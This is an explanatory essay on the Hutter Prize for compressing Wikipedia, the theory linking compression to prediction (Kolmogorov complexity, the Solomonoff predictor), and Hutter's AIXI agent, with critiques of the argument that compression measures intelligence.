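# From Optimal Compression to Optimal Action: Hutter's Argument for the Hutter Prize

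## The Hutter Prize and why compressing data amounts to predicting it

The Hutter Prize is a cash award for losslessly compressing a one-gigabyte extract of the English Wikipedia. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of artificial intelligence, launched it in 2006 and funds it himself. Lossless compression, which zip programs do, makes a file smaller in a way that lets a second program restore the original exactly. Hutter explains on the contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently, and that file size can be measured exactly, unlike intelligence, which is hard to pin down.

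Hutter argues first that a program that compresses a stream of data well can also predict how the stream continues. The second step is that predicting one's environment well is "key for being able to act well", according to the Hutter Prize's list of questions and answers, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. The first step rests on theorems, one of which is only two lines long. The second is more contested, and Hutter needs an idealized agent called AIXI to state it exactly.

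### The contest

The file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia made on 3 March 2006, including markup. The programmer Matt Mahoney runs a companion ranking on the same file, with no prize money or hardware limits. In *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, he writes that the ranking's aim is to encourage research in artificial intelligence and language processing.

Under the Hutter Prize rules, an entrant publishes a compressor that takes enwik9 as input and produces an archive. The archive is a program that must reproduce enwik9 byte for byte when run with no input. The score is the combined size of the compressor and the archive, and neither may use a network, a dictionary or any other outside file. Each must finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the test machine's score on Geekbench 5, a standard speed test. The limit is about 49 hours on one core of the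 laptop Hutter uses for checking. The programs may use up to 10GB of memory and 100GB of disk, but no graphics processor.

The award is 500,000€ multiplied by the fraction by which the new entry is smaller than the old record. The minimum award is 5,000€, so an entry has to improve on the record by at least one percent, a little over a megabyte. The nominal fund stays at 500,000€ after each payout. Each submission goes through at least 30 days of public comment, the winner must release the source code under an open licence, and Hutter has the final say.

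Until 2017, entrants competed to compress enwik8, the first tenth of the file, for a tenth of the money. Alexander Rhatushnyak won all four awards in that period and reduced the total size from Mahoney's baseline of 18.3 million bytes to 15.3 million. Hutter moved the contest to the full gigabyte in 2020. When nobody had beaten the new baseline of 116,673,681 bytes after most of a year, he began to relax the target by 5,000 bytes a day, though the next winning entry would have qualified without the change.

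| Date | Winner | Program | Total size in bytes | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | starlit | 115,352,938 | 9,000€ |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 5,187€ |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 6,911€ |
| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 7,950€ |

The last of these uses 0.886 bits for each eight-bit byte of Wikipedia, compared with about 2.58 for the everyday program gzip. Orav and Knoll achieved this by improving on their predecessor. The program's page, *fx2-cmix*, lists a new order for the articles and a reworked transformation of the Wikipedia markup among the changes, and gives the award date as 8 October 2024. Mahoney's ranking lists the same program at 110,351,665 bytes, most likely because he counts the archive and the decompressor but not the compressor.

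The awards in the contest's tables for both files total 37,895€. The headline figure of 29,945€ on the same page omits the latest award. The true total may be slightly lower than 37,895€, because the questions-and-answers page lists the 2021 award as 8,260€. The questions-and-answers page also lists a record of about 116MB, which is years out of date.

The 2024 record may have been beaten by now. The prize page listed no later winner in June 2026, but people have kept submitting entries. *cmix-obias*, a public repository from August 2026, is described there as a Hutter Prize submission descended from fx2-cmix through Ibrahim Marcouch's cmix-lex, but no total size or award is given. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, a November 2026 article in Tom's Hardware, includes a comparison in which a program called cmix-neif 2.0 reaches 89.35MB after about 49 hours on four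 ordinary processor cores. If that program met the prize's rules, it would cut the record by about 19 percent and earn about 97,000€, more than all earlier awards combined. It is unclear whether its makers entered it, so the last record Hutter is known to have rewarded is 110,793,128 bytes.

### Agents and their goals

Hutter and Shane Legg informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. These terms have fairly precise meanings in Hutter's theory.

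An agent is anything that chooses actions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. On each turn, the agent takes an action a and the environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation o and a reward r. The reward is a number that is higher when things go better for the agent. For a chess program, an action is a move, the observation is the board after the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 on the turn the program wins and 0 on every other turn. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

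The true environment, written μ, is the probability distribution that generates the percepts in response to the actions. Because outcomes may depend partly on chance, a single run is weak evidence of how good a policy is. The theory therefore uses the policy's value V, which is the expected sum of future rewards the policy receives in that environment. Achieving goals then means having a high value, and doing so in a wide range of environments means having a high value under many different μ.

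A program that compresses Wikipedia is a narrow case of this framework. It observes one character after another, but it receives no reward, and nothing it does can change which character comes next.

### From predictor to compressor

Suppose a program reads a file from the start and, before each symbol, assigns a probability to every symbol that might come next. Its log loss on each symbol is log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that actually appeared. The loss is one bit if p was 1/2, two bits if p was 1/4, and zero if p was 1. Multiplying these probabilities gives P, the probability the program assigned to the whole file. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the losses add up to log2(1/P).

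Arithmetic coding is a compression method that stores the file in almost exactly that number of bits. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the piece for the actual first symbol, divides that piece according to the predictions for the second symbol, and so on to the end of the file. Each step multiplies the interval's width by the predicted probability of the actual symbol, so the final width is P. The compressed file is a binary number that identifies a stretch inside this final interval, and it needs more digits when the interval is narrower.

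Suppose a predictor always gives 1 a probability of 0.9, and the data to compress is the three bits 1, 1, 0. The symbol 1 gets the lower nine tenths of every interval. The first 1 leaves the interval from 0 to 0.9, the second leaves 0 to 0.81, and the unlikely 0 takes the top tenth of that, from 0.729 to 0.81. This interval has a width of 0.081, so the log loss is log2(1/0.081), or about 3.6 bits. The five binary digits 11000 can encode the data because they specify the range from 0.75 to 0.78125, which lies inside the interval. To decompress, a program runs the same predictor, divides the interval in the same way, and checks which piece contains the number at each step. Five digits is more than the original three bits, but rounding adds less than two bits to an entire file, however long it is. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, puts the gap between log loss and actual file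 size at a couple of bits for long sequences. He also points out that developers train large language models by minimizing average log loss.

The saving is clearer on longer data. If the predictor gives each correct bit a probability of 0.9, encoding each one takes log2(1/0.9), or about 0.152 bits, so a thousand such bits take up 152 bits instead of a thousand. Real data are rarely this predictable. If the bit with probability 0.9 turns up nine times in ten, each miss takes 3.32 bits and a thousand bits take about 469. An overconfident predictor that assigns 0.99 to the same bits needs about 677. Assigning 0.9 is the best anyone can do without knowing more about when the misses fall, so the 469 bits are due to noise. Misspellings and other accidents in the prize data are noise of this kind and add much the same amount to every entrant's file, which is one reason given in the Hutter Prize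 answers for insisting on lossless compression.

A decompressor needs the predictor to retrace the divisions, so the predictor must be included with the compressed file and counted in its size. Otherwise, one could reduce the coded data to zero bits by writing a predictor that contains all of enwik9 and assigns it probability 1, even though that predictor would be as large as the text. A predictor that treats all files as equally likely is tiny but compresses nothing. The goal is therefore to minimize the combined length of the predictor and the data coded with it.

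This largely rules out neural networks trained beforehand, because their learned parameters take up so much space. But a compressor can start with an untrained network and, for each symbol in the text, predict it, encode it, and then train on it. The decompressor starts with the same untrained network and repeats the training on the text as it recovers it, so the trained parameters don't need to be stored. *tufazip* (He, 2026) reports a program that works mostly this way. It uses a Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with 163 million parameters, which at two bytes each would fill 326MB, about three times the prize record. The program stores only a small pre-trained starter of 4.33MB and the network learns the rest along the way, for a total of 105,388,353 bytes. Tom's Hardware reports that compression and decompression each take about a week on two Nvidia B200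 graphics processors, which puts the program far outside the prize's limits.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, a critical essay on the contest, accepts the reasoning for counting the model's size in the total but objects to the size of the file and the hardware limits. A model one terabyte larger than its rival that saves a hundredth of a bit on every byte would need some 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size. With enough text, the same scoring would favour the larger model, but on a single gigabyte, the large models that have driven recent progress cannot compete. The essay finds almost no visible influence of the prize on mainstream AI after twenty years.

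### From compressor to predictor

Any compressor can also be turned into a predictor. Let C(x) be the number of bits it produces from the data x. If no code is the beginning of another, so that a decoder can detect where each one ends, then the numbers 2^-C(x) add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality) and can serve as probabilities. To predict the next bit of a file, one compresses the file twice, once with a 0 added and once with a 1. If the version ending in 1 is three bits shorter, the predicted odds are eight to one in favour of 1. Programs that write only whole bytes give coarse odds, so with them one has to compare longer continuations.

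Hutter's example is a sequence of a thousand digits that begins 14159 and ends 01989. Someone who sees no pattern in it needs log2(10), or about 3.32, bits per digit to store it, which is 3,322 bits in all, and can only guess the next digit. Someone who recognizes the decimals of π can replace the sequence with a short program that computes them, and can run the program one step further to get digit 1,001. Recognizing π therefore makes both the compression and the prediction possible. A million digits would take 3.3 million bits without that insight, but with it they would take only the same short program plus a few dozen bits to specify where to stop.

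Ordinary compressors fail on this example because they rely on repeated phrases and uneven frequencies, and the digits of π have neither. Yet the digits have a very short description, which raises the question of how short the shortest description of a given file is.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine. A universal machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory and time that can run any program. A million zeros have low complexity, and so do the first million digits of π. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far too few short programs for most sequences of that length to have one.

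Every archive in the contest gives an upper bound on the complexity of enwik9, with the contest's machines as the reference machine. The smallest archives put K(enwik9) at no more than about 110 million bytes. How much lower it is can't be determined from the archives or by any general method, because K is incomputable. To see why, suppose that some program computed K(x) for every x. A slightly longer program could then go through all sequences in order until it found one with complexity above a million bits, and print it. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, which is a contradiction, because no program under a million bits can print that sequence. People can find shorter and shorter programs for a file, but except in special cases they can never know that they have found the shortest.

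### The Solomonoff predictor

Ray Solomonoff, who founded this line of theory in the 1960s, used program length to build a predictor. Consider all programs that compute probabilities for sequences. A program that simply prints one sequence belongs here too, since it gives that sequence probability 1. The Solomonoff predictor mixes them all and gives a program of length L the weight 2^-L, so that every extra bit of length halves a program's say. Its probability for the data x is

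M(x) = the sum, over all programs p, of 2^-L(p) × p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that program p gives to x. To predict the next symbol, divide M of the data with that symbol added by M of the data so far.

A mixture of two programs shows the mechanism. One program is three bits long and always predicts 1 with certainty. The other is two bits long and treats each bit as a fair coin flip. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/4, so the coin program starts with more weight. After ten 1s in a row, the coin program has given the data a probability of 1/1024, so its term in the sum has shrunk to 1/4096, while the other program's term is still 1/8. The mixture now gives the next 1 a probability above 0.999. Its total code length for the ten bits is log2(4096/513), or 2.997 bits. The program that always predicts 1 would need zero bits to encode the same data, so the mixture's extra code length is just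 under that program's three-bit length.

That the mixture's loss came in just under the length of the correct program is no accident. Let the data come from a source μ that some program can compute, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. Then for every x

M(x) ≥ 2^-K(μ) × μ(x), because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, and so

log2(1/M(x)) ≤ log2(1/μ(x)) + K(μ), by taking logarithms.

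The left side is the code length under the Solomonoff predictor. The first term on the right is the code length for someone who knows the true probabilities, and on average no code can beat that. In expectation, therefore, the predictor spends at most K(μ) bits more than the best possible code, and this is the total excess over the whole sequence, however long it runs. (Textbooks often define the mixture in a slightly different way, which adds a constant to the bound; hence the usual wording, "about K(μ) bits".)

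If the shortest program that describes the source has length K(μ) = 10,000 bits, the predictor is expected to waste at most 10,000 bits over a billion bits of data, or one in every hundred thousand. This also limits its prediction errors, because the expected waste equals the sum, over all steps, of the expected loss from using the predictor's probabilities instead of the true ones. For sequences of bits, Pinsker's inequality then implies that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities have an expected sum of at most about 0.35 × K(μ). In this example, the predictor is off by more than 0.1 on at most about 350,000 steps on average, even if the data never end.

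The theorem does not determine when those occasions occur, so they may come early or very late. It also guarantees little when the data are short compared with the description of their source. A program that reproduced the process behind Wikipedia, including everything its writers knew, might well be larger than the compressed encyclopedia, in which case a bound of K(μ) excess bits on a one-gigabyte file is almost useless.

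### The choice of machine

K(x) and the weights of the mixture both depend on the reference machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters. Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U is universal, it can run an interpreter for V, a program that makes U behave like V. Let c be the interpreter's length. Putting the interpreter in front of any program for V gives a program for U, so the complexity of x on U is at most its complexity on V plus c. The same argument with the machines exchanged gives a second constant, and the larger of the two bounds the difference in both directions. Neither constant depends on x. Changing the machine likewise alters the Solomonoff predictor's total code length on any data by at most a constant number of bits.

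A constant may still be large. One can design a universal machine that has enwik9 built in and prints it in response to a one-bit program. On that machine the complexity of enwik9 is one bit. The theorem still holds, but only because any interpreter for such a machine has to contain enwik9 and so takes up as much room as the compressed encyclopedia. The theorem gives no way to decide which machine is fair for a fixed file, so Hutter stipulates that entries must be ordinary Windows or Linux programs that need no additional installations. This strictness has a practical purpose, because the smallest improvement he pays for is about one megabyte, and a software library that contained the right data could supply that much by itself.

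Hutter's first step is sound as long as the data don't depend on what the predictor does, because compression and prediction are then two measures of the same thing. Log loss and file size can be converted into each other for any predictor that runs on a real computer, including the prize entries. But the guarantee of learning from any computable source applies to a predictor that nobody can run, because evaluating its mixture exactly would require knowing what every possible program eventually does, which no procedure can determine.

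Computable predictors can keep a smaller version of the guarantee. If a program mixes N models with equal weights, the same two lines show that it never uses more than log2(N) bits above the best of them, so mixing a thousand models adds at most ten bits. Such a mixture is still only as good as the best model in it. The leading entries in the contest also combine the forecasts of many models, but they use adjustable rules that this argument does not cover. Neither version of the guarantee extends by itself to an agent that acts, because an agent's actions affect the data it receives. The text of enwik9 is the same whatever a compressor predicts, but a chess program that never sacrifices its queen collects no data on how such sacrifices turn out.

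## Hutter's argument, premise by premise

To reach a conclusion about intelligence, Hutter has to get from a fixed text to an agent whose actions change what it observes next. He does this in one short answer in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*. He goes from compression to prediction and from prediction to action, and adds sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions under uncertainty, which shows how to derive optimal actions from a good predictive model. Elsewhere on the page, he concludes that compression ratios "can be regarded as intelligence measures".

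That conclusion needs at least four more premises, which the answer leaves out.

| No. | Premise | Stated by Hutter? | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program that compresses data better also predicts them better. | Yes | *The Hutter Prize and why compressing data amounts to predicting it* |
| 2 | Predicting the environment well is key to acting well. | Yes | *How much better action a better predictor buys* |
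| 3 | Sequential decision theory turns a good model into optimal actions. | Yes | *How AIXI joins prediction to planning* |
| 4 | The agent can do the planning at no cost that matters. | No | *How hard planning is when the model is already known* |
| 5 | The agent already has a reward that expresses its goal. | No | *Where the reward comes from* |
| 6 | The compressed data bear on the consequences of the agent's actions. | No | *Exploration and the choice of prior* |
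| 7 | Small gains in compression, and not only the ideal limit, bring gains in action. | No | *How much better action a better predictor buys* and *Experiments on compressors, predictors and agents* |
| | Conclusion: compression measures progress towards intelligence. | Yes | *What the argument establishes and what it leaves open* |

### The stated premises

The first premise holds for data that don't react to the predictor. Hutter also claims that the model that gives the smallest total size, counting its own length, best predicts future data. That is reasonable if the future data come from the same source. A good model of encyclopedia articles from 2006 should predict other encyclopedia articles well, but its score on enwik9 is weak evidence of how well it would predict a conversation or a chess opponent.

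The word "key" in the second premise is vague. Good prediction isn't necessary for acting well. A player who follows a printed table of the right reply to every position in noughts and crosses never loses, and doesn't need to predict anything. Prediction isn't sufficient either, and Hutter doesn't claim it is. In a nearby answer he names two key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence, compression and utility maximization, and the prize measures only compression. The premise is most plausible for an agent in an unfamiliar environment, where nobody could have written out the right replies in advance.

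Speech recognition is a case where better prediction clearly helps. Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* gives the example of a recording that could be either "recognize speech" or "reckon eyes peach". A recognizer looks for the text s that maximizes P(x|s) × P(s), where P(x|s) is the probability of the sound x given that text and P(s) is the probability that someone would say it. The two phrases sound nearly the same, so the choice depends on P(s), which is what a text compressor has to estimate. A better language model therefore means fewer wrong transcripts. But speech recognition fits the argument unusually well, because the goal is fixed in advance and the recognizer's choice of text doesn't affect what the next speaker says.

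The third premise builds on decision theory and Solomonoff's theory. If an agent knows the true environment μ, decision theory defines the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Hutter (2000) gives backgammon as an example in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. Solomonoff's theory deals with unknown probabilities, but only where the agent can't influence what happens, as in weather forecasting. Hutter designed AIXI for cases where the agent doesn't know the probabilities and its actions affect what happens. His examples include poker and driving a car.

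### The unstated premises

Decision theory defines the best action, but finding it can take a lot of computation. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, a longer report from April 2000, Hutter concedes that an agent facing the travelling salesman problem can know all the distances and still find the shortest route only through an exhaustive internal search. A compression score could show that a program knows the distances, but not that it can find the route.

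The argument also assumes a reward, although a text compressor receives none. Two agents with the same predictor and opposite rewards would score the same on any measure of the predictor, but they would often do opposite things.

Hutter inserts the premise about the data in square brackets, in the phrase "being able to predict [the environment] well". The proof he has just mentioned concerns whatever data the program compresses, but acting well requires predictions about the environment, including how it would respond to actions the agent hasn't tried. In the Human Knowledge Compression Contest answers, Hutter argues that enwik9 holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult, so tuning a compressor to it amounts to tuning it to human environments. He adds that written text is full of descriptions of three-dimensional scenes, from which a program could work out what words mean.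 However, his main example is novels, and enwik9 is an encyclopedia. A program could learn from Wikipedia that thin ice breaks, but that doesn't show it could learn enough to predict the results of its own actions.

Finally, the prize pays for improvements of one percent, while the theory describes an ideal predictor. A smaller file need not reflect more knowledge that an agent would care about. Mahoney points out that enwik9 contains user names, which are hard to compress, and that the order of its articles is partly arbitrary. In a discussion of lossy compression, he also supposes that there are a thousand ways to write a sentence with the same meaning. Choosing among them would take log2(1000), or about 10 bits. At the record's 0.886 bits per byte, a sentence of a hundred characters takes about 89 bits, so about a ninth of those bits would encode phrasing. A program that guessed phrasing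 better could win money without knowing anything more about the world. Conversely, whether a mushroom is edible takes only one bit to encode if both answers are equally likely, but that bit matters more to someone about to eat it than the rest of the article.

### Closely related, key, or equivalent

Hutter and Mahoney make claims of very different strength. Hutter's statement on the prize page that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently is hard to dispute, since it would be true even if prediction were only one of several useful ingredients. Calling prediction "key" is a stronger claim, because it ranks prediction first among those ingredients. Hutter goes much further in his list of reasons for banning lossy compression, where he writes, "Lossless compression implies AI, but lossy compression doesn't."

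That line is literally false, because gzip compresses losslessly and isn't an artificial intelligence. Hutter presumably means lossless compression that is good enough, and he suggests a threshold elsewhere in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest answers. He expects most people to agree that a program has reached artificial general intelligence if it exceeds human performance in human environments, and his test is whether it compresses enwik9 better than a human.

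It is unclear where this threshold lies. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English texts, and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney simulated the guessing game and narrowed the estimate to about 1 bit, to which he adds roughly 0.25 for capitals and punctuation. The 2024 record, set by fx2-cmix, is lower, at 0.886. The comparison is loose, since enwik9 contains a lot of markup that compresses easily, and as of 2009 Mahoney knew of no measurement of how well people predict this file. But if human level is anywhere near one bit per character, fx2-cmix has passed it, and few people would call it an artificial intelligence. So either the threshold is well below one bit per character, or the implication fails.

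Mahoney makes the strongest claim. He writes that Hutter proved in 2000 that finding a rational agent's optimal behaviour is "equivalent to compressing its observations". By his account, the optimal agent guesses that its environment is controlled by the shortest program consistent with everything it has observed so far. This leaves out two parts of AIXI, which averages over all programs that fit the history instead of choosing the shortest, and then maximizes over its actions.

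The averaging can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent is beside a frozen lake, and only two programs fit everything it has observed, one 100 bits long and the other 102. The shorter program predicts that the ice will hold, so that crossing brings a reward of 1. The longer one predicts that the ice will break, for a reward of −10. Walking round the lake brings 0 in both cases. Their weights of 2^-100 and 2^-102 give the shorter program a probability of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. An agent that trusts the shortest program crosses. AIXI calculates that crossing has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, and walks round. The two agents act differently even though they compress the history almost equally well, with the shortest program encoding it in 100 bits and the mixture in about 99.7.

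The maximization matters just as much. AIXI plans ahead by choosing the action with the highest expected total reward at each step, averaging over the percepts that may follow. If it minimized expected total reward instead, its actions would change, but its model and the code length it assigns to any history would stay the same.

"Proved" is also too strong for the 2000 paper, which Mahoney cites alongside Hutter's 2004 book. The paper's convergence result is that the universal mixture's predictions approach the true probabilities along the history that actually occurs. Hutter remarks that the actions are "pure spectators" in this result. He says "we expect" AIXI to act optimally, and he lists rigorous bounds on its value as the major theoretical challenge ahead.

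Hutter's results for the agent are much weaker than those for the predictor, even when the agent's only task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If a 20-bit program generates the sequence, the Solomonoff predictor makes at most about 28 mistakes. The bound Hutter could prove for AIXI, with a horizon of one step, is 2^20, or about a million. Both figures ignore constants that depend on the reference machine. Hutter believed the real number for AIXI was far lower, but admitted he had "only weak arguments" for this.

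### The exchange on comp.ai

Mahoney's wording met resistance in 2006, the year the prize began. On 13 August, James Bowery copied the passage to comp.ai, a moderated Usenet discussion group, in *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence* (Bowery, 2006). He wanted to clear up what he called confusion about compression and AI. He had a stake in the matter because he had suggested Wikipedia as the test data for such a prize.

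In one paragraph of his rationale, Mahoney tried to derive the preference for short programs from probability theory alone, arguing that any distribution over infinitely many programs must make shorter programs more probable than longer ones. Dmitry Kazakov, who wrote the first reply, correctly called this a fallacy. Probabilities have to shrink eventually, because they add up to at most 1, but a distribution can still put nearly all its weight on programs exactly a million bits long. The weight 2^-L is therefore a choice that needs a separate justification. Mahoney referred readers to Hutter's more formal account, and the July 2009 version of the rationale no longer contains the paragraph.

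David Kinny raised two objections on 14 August. He wrote that Hutter's 2000 paper doesn't mention compression, and he asked what anyone could learn about building intelligent machines with realistic resources from a brute-force method that converges "absurdly slowly".

Kinny's statement about the text is correct. No form of the word "compress" occurs in the December 2000 preprint of the paper that Mahoney cites, though Hutter remarks in passing in his longer report from April that the rules of the world "can be highly compressed". The idea is still in both papers, because the universal mixture favours short programs, and a short program that reproduces a long history is a compressed version of it. But neither paper contains a theorem that equates compressing with acting.

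Kinny also granted Mahoney that an agent with an exact model of μ, the true probabilities of its observations, could use that model both to maximize reward and to compress optimally. But it doesn't follow that a program with imperfect knowledge acts a little better whenever it compresses a little better, and the argument for the prize depends on that claim.

Kinny's complaint about resources concerned AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI. By a measure Hutter defines, AIXItl does at least as well as any agent program that is at most l bits long, runs within time t, and comes with a short enough proof that it never overestimates its own performance. This takes time proportional to t × 2^l per step. For l = 1,000, which is a very short program, 2^l is about 10^301. Mahoney describes t and l as limits on the environment, but Hutter places them on the competing agents. Kinny concluded that AIXI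 is of theoretical interest but irrelevant to AI with bounded resources.

Mahoney answered on 22 August that the prize aims to support "the lesser goal of language modeling", not AIXI. He wrote that AIXI needed no experimental support, since it was a proven theoretical result, and that the organizers mentioned it because it helped to justify an admittedly controversial approach to language modelling.

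This reply avoids the objection about resources by making the goal more modest. If the goal is only to model language, compression measures success directly, and planning and reward are irrelevant. But AIXI then gives little support, because it extends Solomonoff's predictor with a way of choosing actions. Mahoney didn't tone down his rationale, which in 2009 still had a section headed "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence". On the same page, however, he answers the question of whether the benchmark will lead to AI with "That is not known."

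### Mahoney's argument from the Turing test

Mahoney has a second argument that doesn't depend on AIXI. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Let P(s) be the probability that people would produce the text s. A machine that could compute P for every text could answer any question q, because the probability that a person would give the answer a is

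P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q),

where qa is the question followed by the answer. The machine picks its answer at random with these probabilities. Suppose the question is "What is 17 times 23?", and P(q) is one in a trillion. If the question followed by "391" has a probability of 0.6 in a trillion, and the question followed by "381" has 0.1 in a trillion, the machine says 391 six times in ten and 381 one time in ten. So would a person, which leaves the judge with nothing to go on. The same formula covers a whole conversation if q stands for everything up to the latest message. An ideal text compressor has to know P, so it contains all that the machine needs.

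The argument assumes that the judge and the human contestant share the same P. Mahoney thinks that dropping this assumption helps the machine, because judges expect people to differ from one another and will attribute small deviations to personality. He also answers the objection that people are intelligent but bad at compressing text. People easily recognize that "roses are red" is more probable than "roses are rod", which is the hard part of compression. But they can't reproduce exactly the same probabilities a second time, as a decompressor must, whereas computers can do this easily.

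Hutter makes a related argument with a fill-in-the-blanks exercise. He removes twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about character data in HTML and XML. Pattern matching is enough to guess some of them, but one missing word is "two", and a reader has to count the types of reference listed later in the sentence to fill it in. In the Human Knowledge Compression Contest answers, he says that a program that restores missing text as well as a human should count as understanding the text equally well.

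Mahoney's machine needs no planner and no reward, because the people whose words it predicts have already planned for their own goals. If it can predict what a chess master would write as the next move, it can play like a chess master. But whereas AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward, Mahoney's machine imitates people, choosing each action as often as they would, so it gets 17 times 23 wrong as often as they do. If its probabilities match theirs after every possible history, it has the same policy as they have, and therefore the same value V in every environment. If they win 30 percent of their games against some chess program, so does the machine. Always giving the most probable answer would remove occasional slips, but not the mistakes that most people make. To do better than the people it copies, the machine would have to rank possible answers by their results, which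 requires a reward and a planner.

The Turing test also covers only what people can show in writing. Mahoney excludes vision and robotics from his claim, and he accepts that some knowledge, such as how to swim, can't come from text. He replies that no written test could detect its absence. That is a fair defence of the Turing test, but Hutter's definition of intelligence requires success in a wide range of environments, including those where an agent has to do more than write. Hutter also writes that the competition is about "creating rational intelligences" rather than imitating a human brain, and for that he needs the argument based on AIXI.

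## How AIXI joins prediction to planning

Unlike Mahoney's imitation machine, AIXI has a planner as well as a predictor. To build it, Hutter started with the best agent for an environment with known probabilities. He then extended Solomonoff's predictor to environments that respond to actions, and replaced the known probabilities with this predictor.

### Planning in a known environment

Suppose the agent knows μ. Let h be the history so far, and let μ(e | h, a) be the probability that action a leads to percept e. The highest value the agent can still reach from h, written V*(h), satisfies

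V*(h) = the maximum, over all actions a, of the sum, over all percepts e, of μ(e | h, a) × (r + V*(hae)),

where r is the reward contained in e, and hae is the history after a and e. Beyond the horizon m, V* is zero. One can therefore calculate the values at the last step, use them to calculate the values one step earlier, and work back to the present. This method is called expectimax, because it alternates expectations over percepts with maxima over actions. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls the resulting agent AIμ. No other policy has a higher value in μ.

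The alternation matters because the agent sees what happens before it chooses again. Suppose a dealer offers 5.5 for a painting today. Tomorrow an auction house will offer either 8 or 2, with equal probability, and a second dealer will offer 4. An owner who waits will take the 8 if it comes and the 4 if it doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. An owner who averaged the auction offers before choosing between tomorrow's buyers would value waiting at 5 and wrongly sell today.

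Chess programs traditionally use minimax, a related method that assumes the opponent always finds the most damaging reply. In the *Marcus Hutter* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter explains that expectimax replaces this worst case with an average, because nature is usually indifferent and other people are sometimes cooperative. Expectimax can still handle a perfect opponent if μ gives the opponent's best reply a probability of 1, and it can do better than minimax against a player with known weaknesses.

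AIμ adds up all rewards up to the horizon because an agent that pursues only the next reward can act very badly. Hutter considers a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and nothing before that. If it looks only one move ahead, it has no reason to prefer one opening move to another. Even with extra rewards for capturing pieces, it would still play very bad chess.

The probabilities in μ may depend on everything that has happened so far. Most methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, assume instead that the current situation contains all the relevant information. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Hutter gives the example of someone who returns to a city and should still avoid a street they found dangerous long ago.

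### Predicting what follows an action

For an agent that doesn't know μ, Hutter uses a universal mixture ξ.

Consider programs that read the agent's actions one at a time and print a percept after each. A program must print its percept before it reads the next action, so it can't use the future to explain the past. The mixture is

ξ(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ) = the sum of 2^-L(q) over all programs q that print e₁…eₖ when they read a₁…aₖ.

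These programs are deterministic, but together they cover environments that involve chance. A program that models ten coin flips can contain a list of the ten results, which adds ten bits to its length. There are 1,024 possible lists, and a program containing one of them gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the shorter program without a list. This equals the probability of a particular sequence of ten fair coin flips.

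The actions stand to the right of the bar because ξ takes them as given and assigns probabilities only to percepts. In terms of compression, log2(1/ξ) is the number of bits needed to store the percepts for someone who already has the actions. Hutter explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview why the actions aren't predicted: "You don't care about predicting it because you're doing it."

A predictor that treated actions and percepts as a single stream could forecast the agent's behaviour without identifying which actions were good. If the agent had opened its last fifty chess games badly, the predictor would expect another bad opening. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, does predict its own actions. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), it keeps a mixture of policies and gives more weight to those that have predicted its actions well. But it still needs estimates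 of future reward to choose an action, and it gets them from experience instead of a full expectimax calculation.

The probabilities ξ gives to the possible next percepts add up to less than 1, because some programs stop or run forever without printing anything more. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions earlier work that interprets the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, which means entering a state where every later reward is zero. If all other rewards were negative, such an agent would seek death as the best outcome. Hutter's 2003 article rules this out by assuming that rewards are never negative.

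### The formula

The last step is to put ξ where μ was. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes AIXI in a single line, using a for actions, o for observations and r for rewards, where his early papers had y for actions and x for percepts. With each o and r combined into a percept e, the action at step k is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

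Here max(a) is the highest value over all actions, Σ(e) is the sum of the values for all percepts, and arg max is the action with the highest value.

| Part of the formula | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-L(q), inside ξ | Gives shorter programs more weight before any data arrive | Prediction |
| The sum over programs q, inside ξ | Keeps the programs that fit the history and combines their forecasts | Prediction |
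| Σ(eₖ) to Σ(eₘ) | Averages over the percepts that may follow | Planning |
| max and arg max | Choose the best action at each step | Planning |
| m | Sets how far ahead the agent looks | Planning |
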